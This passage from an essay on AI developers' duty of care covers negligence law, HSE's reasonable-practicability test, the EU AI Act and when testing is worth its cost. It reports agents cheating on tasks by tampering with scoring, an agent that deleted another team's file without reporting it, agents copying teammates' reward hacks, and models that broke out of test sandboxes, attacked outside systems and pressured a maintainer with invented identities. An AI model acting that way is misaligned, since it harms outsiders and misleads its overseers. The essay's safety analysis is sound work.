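Courts judge care by what a reasonably prudent developer would do, whatever the defendant knew. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that an unpaid hobbyist would have to know the common techniques just as a paid expert would. Following industry standards is no defence if the whole industry takes too little care. But courts would not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice.

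Choi thinks that customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, may fit AI better while practices are changing so quickly. Under that standard, liability depends on whether the defendant departed from an established custom of the profession. But companies racing one another can all adopt the same inadequate custom. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one company's irresponsible practices will weaken the others' incentives to be careful. Custom is good evidence of what a developer could have done, but it should not limit what the developer owes.

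Hand's formula also treats a dollar the developer spends as equal to a dollar an outsider loses. That is hard to defend when the developer, not the outsider, chose the risk and collects the revenue.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law favours the people at risk when a danger is weighed against the burden of reducing it. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable for a mine's owner to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

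HSE builds its guidance on the *Edwards* judgment. It says that spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, decided before Parliament passed the 1974 Act to which HSE applies it. When the House of Lords considered that Act in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey spoke of weighing the likelihood of a risk against the means and cost of eliminating it. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance. The moral case for favouring safety in this weighing doesn't depend on how firmly *Edwards* supports it, because doing so puts a rough number on Ross's view that avoiding harm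 matters more than producing benefits.

HSE has no formula for deciding when a safeguard's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. But its guidance on cost-benefit analysis records a rule of thumb that its nuclear inspectors took from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. Under that rule, the cost could be up to 3 times the benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public, and 10 times for high risks to the public.

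Some limits also normally apply whatever the cost of meeting them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the highest tolerable risk of death at one in 1,000 a year for a worker and one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public who bears it in society's wider interest. HSE regards a higher risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Hazardous industries generally treat a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable, according to Risktec, a risk consultancy. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk if the company has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. The legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies below one in a million.

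This combination handles Smith's roulette player better than a probability limit does. A one in 600,000 chance of killing the sleeper is well under the public limit. But the player fails the test of reasonable practicability, because putting the gun down would eliminate the risk with practically no sacrifice.

But HSE's limits, like any limits on each person's risk, don't account for how many people share that risk, so they are a poor guide to the largest AI risks. Under them, even a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction would look broadly acceptable. HSE recognises the problem on a smaller scale. It says society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect this.

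HSE's limits also have a public origin, unlike AI developers' own thresholds. HSE published its guidance on tolerable nuclear risk because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended it. Layfield thought that public opinion should underlie how risk is evaluated, and that the public did not yet have enough information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated.

### Residual risk in the EU AI Act

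Under Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must eliminate or reduce identified risks as far as "technically feasible" through design and development, and add suitable controls for those they cannot eliminate. The remaining, or residual, risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but does not specify how far they must reduce them.

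Read on its own, "technically feasible" is stricter than "reasonably practicable", since a very expensive safeguard can still be feasible. HSE rejects such a standard as a sole test. It would require a furniture maker to keep its workshop as clean as a medicine factory, because the equipment to do so exists. But Article 9 also refers to "appropriate" measures, which leaves room to argue about cost, and "acceptable" is very vague until a regulator or court defines it. A developer that wants to be confident it complies with the Act would do better to show that it had good reasons for ruling out further safeguards than to declare the remaining risk acceptable.

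### Two safeguards for the invented agent

With *p* still at one in 100,000, suppose the developer is considering two safeguards. An access list would limit the agent to systems that the customer has named and shown to be its own. It costs $5 million a year and prevents 80 of the year's 100 incidents, worth $16 million. The developer could also hire people to review suspicious sessions before the agent acts. Human review costs $10 million and prevents ten of the remaining 20 incidents, worth $2 million.

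Every standard requires the developer to adopt the access list. The list costs less than the harm it prevents, so omitting it fails Hand's formula and therefore also the stricter British test. It is technically feasible, and it would be hard to call a $20 million risk acceptable when spending $5 million would remove four-fifths of it.

Hand's formula does not require human review, because the review would cost $10 million and prevent only $2 million of expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to spend up to $6 million, so human review would still not be required. With a factor of 10, the limit would rise to $20 million and human review would be compulsory. Under the AI Act, the answer depends on whether "technically feasible" or "appropriate" is given priority.

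It matters that the calculation takes the safeguards separately. Together they cost $15 million and prevent $18 million of losses, so they would pass Hand's formula even though human review costs $1 million for every $200,000 incident it prevents. HSE tells its inspectors to compare each option with the present situation, and to expect the combination with the lowest residual risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. Taken literally, this guidance would require a developer with no safeguards to buy both, while one that already had the access list might not have to add human review. A developer's duty shouldn't depend on the order in which it buys safeguards. It makes more sense to judge each separable safeguard by what it adds, and let the disproportion factor provide the extra protection.

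The nuclear inspectors' factors apply to dangers to people's lives and health. For financial losses that the developer will repay, a factor of 2 or 3 seems enough, and the developer may omit human review. If some of the damaged systems belong to hospitals, $200,000 is no longer the right measure of the harm, and a factor near 10 is much easier to defend.

The developer also need not treat all sessions alike. HSE points out that a measure may be too expensive across a whole system but reasonably practicable at the most dangerous locations. Suppose 5% of sessions involve hospitals and similar systems and account for half of the losses that human review would prevent. Reviewing only those sessions would cost about $500,000 and prevent $1 million of losses, so it would be required even under Hand's formula.

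All of this depends on *p*, which no developer knows precisely before release. HSE says that companies should vary their assumptions and check whether the answer changes, particularly when they use a calculation to reject a safeguard. If each safeguard prevents the same share of incidents whatever the rate, the developer must adopt it when *p* is above the value given for it below.

| Safeguard | Hand's formula | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
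|---|---|---|---|
| Access list | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 960,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Human review, once the access list is in place | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The access list is still justified even if the developer has overestimated *p* threefold. The case against human review is less secure, because if the true rate is one in 50,000, only twice the estimate, a factor of 3 is enough to make review necessary. A developer that rejects a safeguard because of an estimate should be able to show that the estimate is good enough to support the decision.

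### What counts as practicable

HSE counts the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safeguard, and any productivity lost as a direct result. If the access list made the agent slower, the value of the lost work would count. But the developer has to subtract whatever it gains from the safeguard. If human review also saved $5 million in refunds to customers, its net cost would be $5 million, and the developer would have to adopt it under a factor of 3.

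How far a company must reduce harm does not depend on its ability to pay or on the project's financial viability. A start-up owes outsiders the same precautions as a large company does, and if it can't afford them, it must not release the agent.

Delay counts against a safeguard, because the test in *Edwards* covers time as well as money. HSE expects companies to limit such delay, for example by fitting a new guard during maintenance that they had already planned. A developer can similarly build some safeguards into its next scheduled model update. Delay may also lose a developer sales if a rival launches first. Those losses would be real, but it is better to leave them out, because if every developer could count them in full, competition alone would lower the standard for all of them. HSE likewise leaves out a company's finances so that companies compete on equal terms.

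HSE accepts that it cannot reject a dangerous design if the company has no other way to pursue its essential purpose, though it expects this to be rare. A company that sells an agent for running commands doesn't have to remove the agent's ability to run them. A company that publishes weights so that researchers can study how the model works internally has a better case for publishing than one that only wants more people to use its assistant, since a hosted service would achieve that. Even then, the company must reduce the risks of the option it has chosen, perhaps by keeping the most dangerous material out of the training data.

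In most industries, companies seldom need these calculations because they can follow established good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) treats good practice as the minimum and does not let companies use cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. Where an accident could harm many people, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable. That is a sensible rule for AI developers, whose estimates of how likely rare failures are tend to be little better than guesses. A developer that can isolate a test from the internet with little expense or effort should do so, without first estimating the chance that the model will attack someone.

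For a new technology with little established good practice, HSE wants companies to follow the practice that exists, look for further measures, and presume that they will adopt them. What competitors have already achieved is useful evidence of what is possible.

### What some developers already achieve

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

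Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This kind of behaviour could harm outsiders.

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its newer Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. More than one company has reached low rates, so they are technically possible.

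They may not be reasonably practicable for everyone, however. HSE warns its inspectors not to assume that a standard is reasonably practicable just because a few employers have adopted it, since the inspectors don't yet know what it costs. Gray Swan's results don't show what OpenAI spent or gave up to reach 0.8% either, or whether its competitors know how to do the same. HSE does suggest that designers of new plants compare their designs with the safety levels of the best existing plants. By that measure, a developer planning to release a new agent that cheats in half of its runs should have to justify that rate. It might have a good reason, such as a tightly restricted use in which cheating can do little damage.

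The rates are rough. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking of two models a few points apart means little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to this uncertainty. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

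A different test can produce a different ranking. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reported that the two Anthropic models cheated less often, in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs, than the three OpenAI models, which cheated in 11.4% to 14.1%. The models were older than those in the earlier test, and the tasks were different. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

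A cheating rate is also different from a harm rate, because most cheating doesn't damage an outside system. If 0.8% of the invented agent's ten million sessions did, there would be 80,000 incidents and $16 billion in losses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about misbehaving agents and uses a language model to sort them by severity. The model rated 40.7% of 3,607 reports as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Even these proportions are uncertain, because nobody has verified the reports and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures. A developer can use Gray Swan's results to judge whether its agent is unusually prone to misbehave, but not to determine *p*.

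A low rate of cheating may not last when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did so when the cheat they saw had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Developers of multi-agent products therefore need to test the agents in groups. The results also suggest that removing a detected cheat from the shared record before other agents see it would be a simple precaution.

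### How much risk the agent itself should take

Agents also take risks on other people's behalf. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that developers therefore have to decide what attitude to risk an agent should have. Two agents with the same information and goals can act differently because one accepts gambles that the other refuses.

Two coin tosses illustrate the difference between risk neutrality and risk aversion. One pays 10 on heads and costs 1 on tails, while the other pays 1,000,010 on heads and costs 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, so a risk-neutral agent, which looks only at expected value, is indifferent between them. A risk-averse agent prefers the small bet because the large one has a 50% chance of ruin. Most people are risk-averse to some degree.

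Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to choose an agent's attitude to risk. If the agent is a proxy for its user, it should take the risks that the user would take. If it is more like an off-the-shelf tool, the developer should set its attitude or keep it within narrow limits. The proxy model suits risks to the user's own files and money but is a bad fit for risks to outsiders, because a reckless user has no right to gamble with a stranger's data and so cannot give an agent that right.

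Suppose the invented agent needs disk space and finds an old folder. Asking about the folder and waiting for an answer would cost the customer $30. Deleting it without asking has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying data that an outside firm needs, which would cost that firm $20,000. The expected loss is $20, so a risk-neutral agent that weighs everyone's money equally will delete the folder. If it faces 100,000 such choices in a year, it will destroy about 100 firms' data. The developer could instead have the agent count outsiders' losses double, in line with a disproportion factor of 2. The expected loss would then count as $40, more than the $30 cost of asking, so the agent would ask first.

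An attitude to risk that is harmless in a person can be dangerous in an AI agent, which may act on it millions of times. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that some people think very small probabilities should play no part in a decision. Someone who ignores a one in 100,000 chance of damaging a stranger's computer will probably never regret it, but an agent that does so in each of ten million sessions will damage about 100 computers. The developer should therefore decide how much small risk to outsiders the agent may tolerate based on how many times it will take that risk.

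The agent also needs a rule for when it can't estimate the risk, such as when it doesn't know who owns a server. A reasonable default is to ask or to choose an action it can undo. This delays and frustrates customers somewhat, but much less than having a person review every suspicious session would. The developer would have to test whether the agent follows this rule, because four of the models in Kouremetis's experiment cheated more after he told them not to.

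## Deciding how much to investigate before acting

A developer can guard only against dangers it knows about or suspects, and looking for them takes time and money. Nobody can test a model in every situation where it might be used, so a duty to assess safety "thoroughly" must have a limit, as must the duty to "minimise" harm. That limit depends on why developers have a duty to investigate.

### A puzzle about the duty to find out

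Some philosophers, including Ross in his later work, have held that people's duties depend on what they believe about their situation. Such duties are easier to follow, because a person can hardly fail by accident to do what she believes will keep a promise, even though she can easily break the promise itself by accident.

Holly Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that such theories have a "fatal flaw" because they cannot properly require anyone to gather information. (She is not the Smith of the toaster example.) Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, sets out Smith's main case. Claire, a manager, must lay off one employee. Justice favours laying off the least productive, but Claire doesn't know who that is. If she investigates, she will have a duty to lay off that employee. If she doesn't, she will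 have a duty to choose the second-best solution, which is to lay off Max, the most recent hire. She will do her duty in either case.

Holly Smith argues that taking on a weightier duty and fulfilling it is no better than doing the same with a lighter one. In her example, one friend asks Devon to look after a cat and another asks him to look after a goldfish, and each friend can find someone else if he declines. Breaking a promise about the cat would be worse, but that gives Devon no reason to choose the cat. Smith concludes that people earn no credit for fulfilling a duty they have created, although breaking it counts against them. Learning something also creates a duty, so Claire gains nothing by learning.

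The same reasoning would benefit a careless developer. Suppose its duty is to withhold any model it believes to be dangerous. If it tests a model and finds a serious flaw, it must withhold the model, but if it never tests, it never forms that belief and can release the model without breaching its duty.

Adding a separate duty to seek information doesn't obviously help. Holly Smith thinks such duties give bad advice, give too little detail or lack a rationale. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), for example, a duty to question all one's beliefs is poor advice, and a duty to reflect to some reasonable degree is too vague to help. Telling AI developers to "test thoroughly" is vague in the same way.

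### Two replies

Swenson replies that some ways of doing one's duty are still regrettable. He compares an employer who pays a living wage with one who can't afford to and pays as close to it as possible. Both act as they should, but the second falls short of an ideal of justice. Claire also falls short of an ideal if she lays off Max without investigating. Devon doesn't fall short of any ideal by choosing the goldfish, because the ideal of promise-keeping only requires keeping one's promises. So Claire has a reason to investigate, but Devon has no similar reason to take the cat.

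In *Duty and Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach objects that Swenson never defines what it means to come closer to an ideal. If Claire could learn the facts only by invading her employees' privacy, doing so would bring her closer to the ideal in one respect and further from it in another. Swenson's account also gives no guidance when an investigation might reach the wrong answer, as any safety test might.

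Lee-Stronach's own solution uses degrees of confidence. Suppose Claire must lay off either Max or Mina. She may have no belief about which of them is less productive, yet think each is about equally likely to be. If laying off the wrong person has a value of −1 and laying off the right one has a value of 0, the expected value of choosing now is about −0.5. If she investigates first, with 99% accuracy, it is about −0.01. She must therefore investigate, even though fulfilling the resulting duty earns her no credit.

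This reply is more useful to a developer because it can help determine how much testing is enough. It also explains why it is wrong to release a model without testing it. The developer has not concluded that the model is dangerous, but knows that it might be. However, a developer that feels certain its model is safe would see no value in testing it, so the calculation has to use the confidence that the evidence supports, which is rarely very high for a new and untested model.

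### Steps to take, and how many

The philosopher Gideon Rosen describes people's duties to inquire before acting as "procedural" obligations. *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* (Pongiglione, 2021) gives the everyday example of a driver who should check that nobody is standing behind the car before reversing. According to *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman, 2011), Rosen means duties to do things such as ask questions, take careful notes and stop to think, rather than duties to know the answer. A developer can therefore fulfil its duty to inquire and still miss a flaw.

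*Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (Rosen 1999), a set of notes for a paper, gives the example of Ed, who strays onto private land while walking in the woods. Ed is to blame for trespassing if he carelessly missed clear signs, but not if he watched for signs and still missed them, even though he could have looked up the boundaries at the municipal office beforehand. Rosen calls this standard ordinary prudence and contrasts it with maximal prudence, which means doing everything possible to reduce risk.

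By the standards of ordinary prudence, Ed needs to investigate little, because a lost walker does little damage. Someone whose mistake could hurt many people needs to investigate much more. Hartford (2019), in *How Much Should a Person Know?*, quotes Alexander Guerrero's view that the duty to find out grows with the moral stakes. Pongiglione reports Steve Vanderheiden's proposal that states and firms should have the most demanding duties to know, because they can find out more than individuals can. A company about to release an agent that runs commands on other people's computers faces high stakes and has the means to investigate.

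### The developer who skips the tests and is lucky

Suppose a developer releases an agent without testing it, but the agent happens to have no serious flaw and nobody gets hurt. If the duty to inquire comes entirely from the duty not to harm, the developer may seem to have done nothing wrong. That would be a reason to think that the duty to inquire is independent of the duty not to harm.

It would be hard to explain what a developer has to find out if the duty to investigate didn't depend on the duty not to harm people. Hartford imagines Bob, whose factory releases huge amounts of waste. Bob ought to learn what the waste does to his neighbours, but his business gives him no duty to learn about the Mexican-American War or dinosaur feathers. The duty not to harm people explains the difference. It also explains why a developer must test an agent that can run commands much more thoroughly than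 a model that sorts holiday photographs.

A developer that releases an agent without good grounds for thinking it safe does wrong even if the agent harms no one, because the duty not to harm implies a duty not to expose people to unjustified risk. The developer has failed to take the care it owed to outsiders. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger wrongs the stranger in the same way, even if the chamber is empty. The duty to inquire therefore derives from the duty not to harm, but a developer can breach the duty to inquire without harming anyone.

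A developer may also have to run tests that are unlikely to reveal anything, because it promised to or because a statute requires it. If neither applies, the developer does no wrong by skipping a test from which it would learn practically nothing about risks to other people.

### Why not looking is no excuse

When an untested model causes harm, the developer may say it didn't know about the flaw. Ignorance is often a good excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who presses a button he takes to be a light switch and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameless unless he is to blame for his mistake, for instance because he ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers think blameworthy ignorance, usually called culpable ignorance, isn't a full excuse.

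Some philosophers, called volitionists, think culpable ignorance is rare. They say John is to blame for missing the sign only if he knew at the time that he should read it, or if he didn't know because of something he had done earlier that he knew was wrong. This would make many careless people blameless too. William FitzPatrick replies that people can also be to blame for ignorance that comes from faults such as overconfidence, laziness or dismissiveness, provided they could reasonably have been expected to do better.

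A developer that has skipped its tests usually can't use the volitionists' argument anyway, because it knows that it hasn't looked for flaws. Harman describes Alice, who spoons a white substance into Bob's coffee while thinking it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. Alice doesn't know that she is poisoning Bob, but she is still directly to blame for doing so, regardless of how she came to be unsure. A developer that sees a 10% chance of a serious flaw and releases the model untested is in a similar position, though the chance of harm is lower and more people are at risk.

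Sometimes a company avoids information because it suspects what it would learn. Licon (2025), in *You Oughta Know*, discusses Winston, who likes meat and throws away leaflets about animal suffering because he expects them to persuade him. Licon argues that people like Winston have a duty to get the information they are avoiding, but he also thinks a vague suspicion can leave someone with plausible deniability. Allowing a developer that excuse is too generous, because it can check its suspicion in a laboratory and the people at risk have no way to check for themselves.

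Running tests isn't enough if the developer won't accept the results. In another version of Hartford's example, Bob commissions an investigation that finds almost conclusive evidence that his waste is toxic. He seizes on a few inconsistencies, decides that the waste is probably harmless and carries on, because stopping would be expensive. He is hardly less to blame than if he hadn't investigated at all.

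Ignorance is a much better excuse when a developer had no reason to suspect there was anything to find. Philosophers call this deep ignorance. In 1958, few South African shoppers could have known that the potatoes they bought from the Bethal district were produced by brutal prison labour. After a widely publicised boycott in 1959, their ignorance was much harder to excuse. Similarly, since OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no developer of capable agents can say it had no reason to check for such behaviour.

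Hartford worries that a duty to uncover one's deep ignorance would overwhelm ordinary people, who could spend their whole lives reading about harms they might be contributing to. This is less of a problem for a developer, which has to study the effects of its own models and can hire people to do it. But the developer needs to spend part of its effort on open-ended exploration, because it can't write a test for a danger that nobody has thought of.

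### What courts expect of manufacturers

American product liability law treats the duty to test as derived in much the same way. Bexis (2007), writing on a blog about the defence of drug and device makers, argues that a missing test injures people only through something else, such as a bad design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. Bexis (2010) quotes a Pennsylvania court that refused to recognise a separate claim for negligent failure to test in a case against Philip Morris. The lucky developer would therefore have nobody to compensate under these rules. That doesn't show that it took enough care, since this branch of law deals with injuries.

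After someone is hurt, courts look closely at what the manufacturer could have found out. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), summarised in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a car collapsed because the spokes of one wheel were made of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable maker and didn't know about the defect, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed it. New York's highest court held that buying the wheel from someone else did not free Buick from its duty to inspect. It mattered that people other than the buyer would use the car "without new tests". A developer that builds on another company's published weights should expect the same ruling if it relies on that company's reputation.

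Token testing doesn't satisfy the courts either. *Avoiding product liability claims* describes *International Harvester Co. v. Sharoff*, in which a federal appeals court held a manufacturer liable for doing no more than a visual inspection and a spot check. In most such cases, courts have also held manufacturers liable when the court could identify a different test that would have exposed the defect. This comes close to judging with hindsight, because such a test is easy to think of after an accident. A developer can partly protect itself by recording, before release, which tests it considered and why it left some out.

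Manufacturers must also keep up with what other people have discovered. ELR's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973) summarises the case of an insulation worker who developed two diseases from 33 years of exposure to asbestos. The makers had not tested their products and had ignored research that had been public for more than 30 years. The court held them strictly liable. Alexi's *What is the current state of the law on the duty* quotes a 2013 drug case in which a federal court in California said that a manufacturer must have "the knowledge and skill of an expert in the field".

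The duty to investigate has a limit. In another asbestos case, in 1991, California's Supreme Court let manufacturers defend themselves against a failure-to-warn claim by proving that science could not have revealed the risk at the time (Los Angeles Times, 1991). In a later case about a prescription drug, Justice Mosk said a maker must warn about dangers that are known or "reasonably scientifically knowable". Much of what is knowable about an AI model is unpublished, because only its developer has been able to study it. If "knowable" covered only published findings, the developer could limit what the law required of it by not running experiments. It makes more sense to include whatever competent testing of the model would have shown.

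### When to stop testing

Suppose a release is worth $100 million. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would cost outsiders $500 million. If the developer releases it untested, the expected value in millions is

100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50

Now suppose that a test would find the flaw, if there is one, 80% of the time, and that the developer would then withhold the model. There is a 90% chance that the model is sound and brings in $100 million. There is an 8% chance that the test finds a flaw and the developer gets nothing. That leaves a 2% chance that the test misses a flaw, so that the release does a net $400 million of damage. Before the cost of the test, the expected value is

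0.9 × 100 + 0.08 × 0 − 0.02 × 400 = 82

The test adds $32 million before its cost is subtracted, so the developer should run it if it costs less than that. If the test costs $20 million, the total is $62 million, which is better than the $50 million from releasing untested. If it costs $40 million, the total is $42 million, which is worse.

A quicker way to get the $32 million is to multiply the chance of a flaw (0.1) by the chance of finding it (0.8) and by what the developer saves by not releasing a flawed model ($400 million). A test is worth nothing to a developer that would release the model whatever the result, because that developer would save nothing.

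A developer can use the same method to decide when to stop testing. If the model passes the first test, the chance of a flaw drops from 10% to about 2.2%. A second test that is just as good at finding whatever the first one missed would be worth about $7 million, so the developer shouldn't pay $20 million for it. If the second test tends to miss the same flaws as the first, it is worth even less. A developer should therefore prefer tests that tend to miss different flaws, and stop when no remaining test is worth its cost.

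False alarms make a test less valuable. If the first test also wrongly flagged one sound model in ten, and the developer withheld those too, its value would fall from $32 million to $23 million. A test is more valuable if the developer can repair the flaws it finds. If a $10 million repair would fix a flawed model, a test without false alarms would be worth about $39 million.

The least reliable number is usually the 10% estimate of the chance of a flaw. The test is worth its $20 million price only if that chance is above 6.25%, so a developer that wants to avoid testing need only persuade itself that the chance is 5%. Suppose the evidence supports anything from 5% to 15%. Testing is better at the top of that range and worse at the bottom. Lee-Stronach's rule forbids an option only if another is clearly better, so it would permit the developer to skip the test. This is awkward because the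 range tends to be wider when a developer knows less, so knowing less can make it permissible to skip the test.

### Whether profit counts as much as strangers' losses

Like Hand's formula, these calculations give equal weight to the developer's money and outsiders' losses. If the developer counts outsiders' losses double, the results change considerably. The table gives the expected value of each choice in millions of dollars.

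| | Release untested | Test for $20 million | Test for $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' losses counted once | 50 | 62 | 42 |
| Outsiders' losses counted double | 0 | 52 | 32 |

Even the dearer test is now clearly worthwhile, and the less expensive one is worthwhile across the whole range from 5% to 15%.

Suppose the whole $100 million is the developer's profit. Skipping the test raises outsiders' expected losses from $10 million to $50 million. The developer saves the test's $40 million cost and keeps $8 million of expected profit from flawed models that the test would have stopped. If everyone's money counts equally, the developer may skip the test, because its $48 million gain is larger than the outsiders' $40 million loss.

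That $8 million shouldn't count, because it is profit from selling a model with a flaw that a test would have revealed, and the developer has no good claim to it. Without it, the two sides are equal, and the smallest extra weight on outsiders' losses makes the test compulsory. The problem is more obvious when profits are larger. If the release were worth $1 billion, that would outweigh outsiders' losses even if they were counted double, so the developer would release the model even after finding the flaw. The test would then be worth nothing, and a sufficiently lucrative model would never need testing, even though outsiders' claims do not weaken as the developer's profits grow.

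There is some case for giving the cost of a test the same weight as the losses it might prevent. The interests of the developer's owners and staff count too, and money spent on a nearly useless test could have paid for a better one. Equal weighting is also reasonable if the developer will repay every loss, because it then bears the costs of both testing and not testing. But a start-up with $50 million can't guarantee $500 million in compensation without insurance.

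A developer that won't have to pay for strangers' losses has a financial incentive to skip even the less expensive test. If it releases the model untested, it makes $100 million whether or not there is a flaw. If it tests first, it expects $92 million minus the test's $20 million cost, or $72 million. Because skipping the test leaves it $28 million better off, its own judgement that the test isn't worthwhile deserves little trust. Such a developer should count strangers' financial losses at least double.

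## Carrying out a safety assessment and checking its reliability

Tests are only one part of a safety assessment. A developer also has to describe what it is releasing, work out what could go wrong, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A mistake in any of these steps can make good test results misleading.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full procedure for developers of the most capable models. The European Commission offers it as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. When the Code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called its Safety and Security chapter the clearest account yet of the testing the EU expects.

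Under the Code, a developer identifies a model's risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must finish before it puts the model on the market, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. During development it also runs quicker checks at points it chose in advance, for instance each time training has used a certain amount of computing power.

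The Code covers only "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The hypothetical agent's $20 million of expected losses would probably be too small to qualify. But the same steps work for smaller harms, with less effort spent on each.

### Describing the agent and its hazards

The developer first describes what it plans to release. The Code applies to models rather than finished products, but developers following it should also consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, because both affect what the model does. For the invented agent, the description would cover which programs it can run, whose passwords it holds, how long it can work before a person checks on it, and who will use it and for what. Even with identical weights, an agent that works for ten minutes in one folder needs different tests from one that works all night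 with an administrator's password.

Next the developer looks for hazards. Every developer that signs the Code must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other hazards, and can draw on past incidents, published research, and interviews with experts or with people the model could affect. For the invented agent, the developer could sensibly ask outside firms which of their systems would be hardest to restore.

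The Code divides the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities (what the model tends to do) and affordances (what its circumstances allow it to do). Harm often requires all three. Suppose a customer asks the agent to recover a file that turns out to be on a supplier's server. The agent has no permission to enter the server, but it finds an old password in the customer's notes, logs in and overwrites the supplier's records. The harm depends on the agent's ability to use the password, its tendency to carry on without permission, and its connection to the supplier's network. To test for this, the testers need to build a task that the agent can't finish within its permissions. The Code also requires open-ended testing, to look for behaviour that no scenario covers.

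### Preventing harm during the tests

A developer has to make its tests safe before running them. In September 2026, Anthropic gave a detailed account of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

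Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. It later decided it had trusted that reasoning too much. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

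The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, except that it had provided the internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. Across ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

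AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools, and it admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to think that it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, so the behaviour went on for up to three days before a general security system detected unusual traffic. AISI then shut everything down within about an hour.

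The targets of these attacks had the same claim to be left alone as they would have had against a commercial product, even though the attackers were taking part in a safety test. The Code allows developers to proceed only if risks are acceptable. This rule covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its release, so a developer should assess the risks of a dangerous test before starting it.

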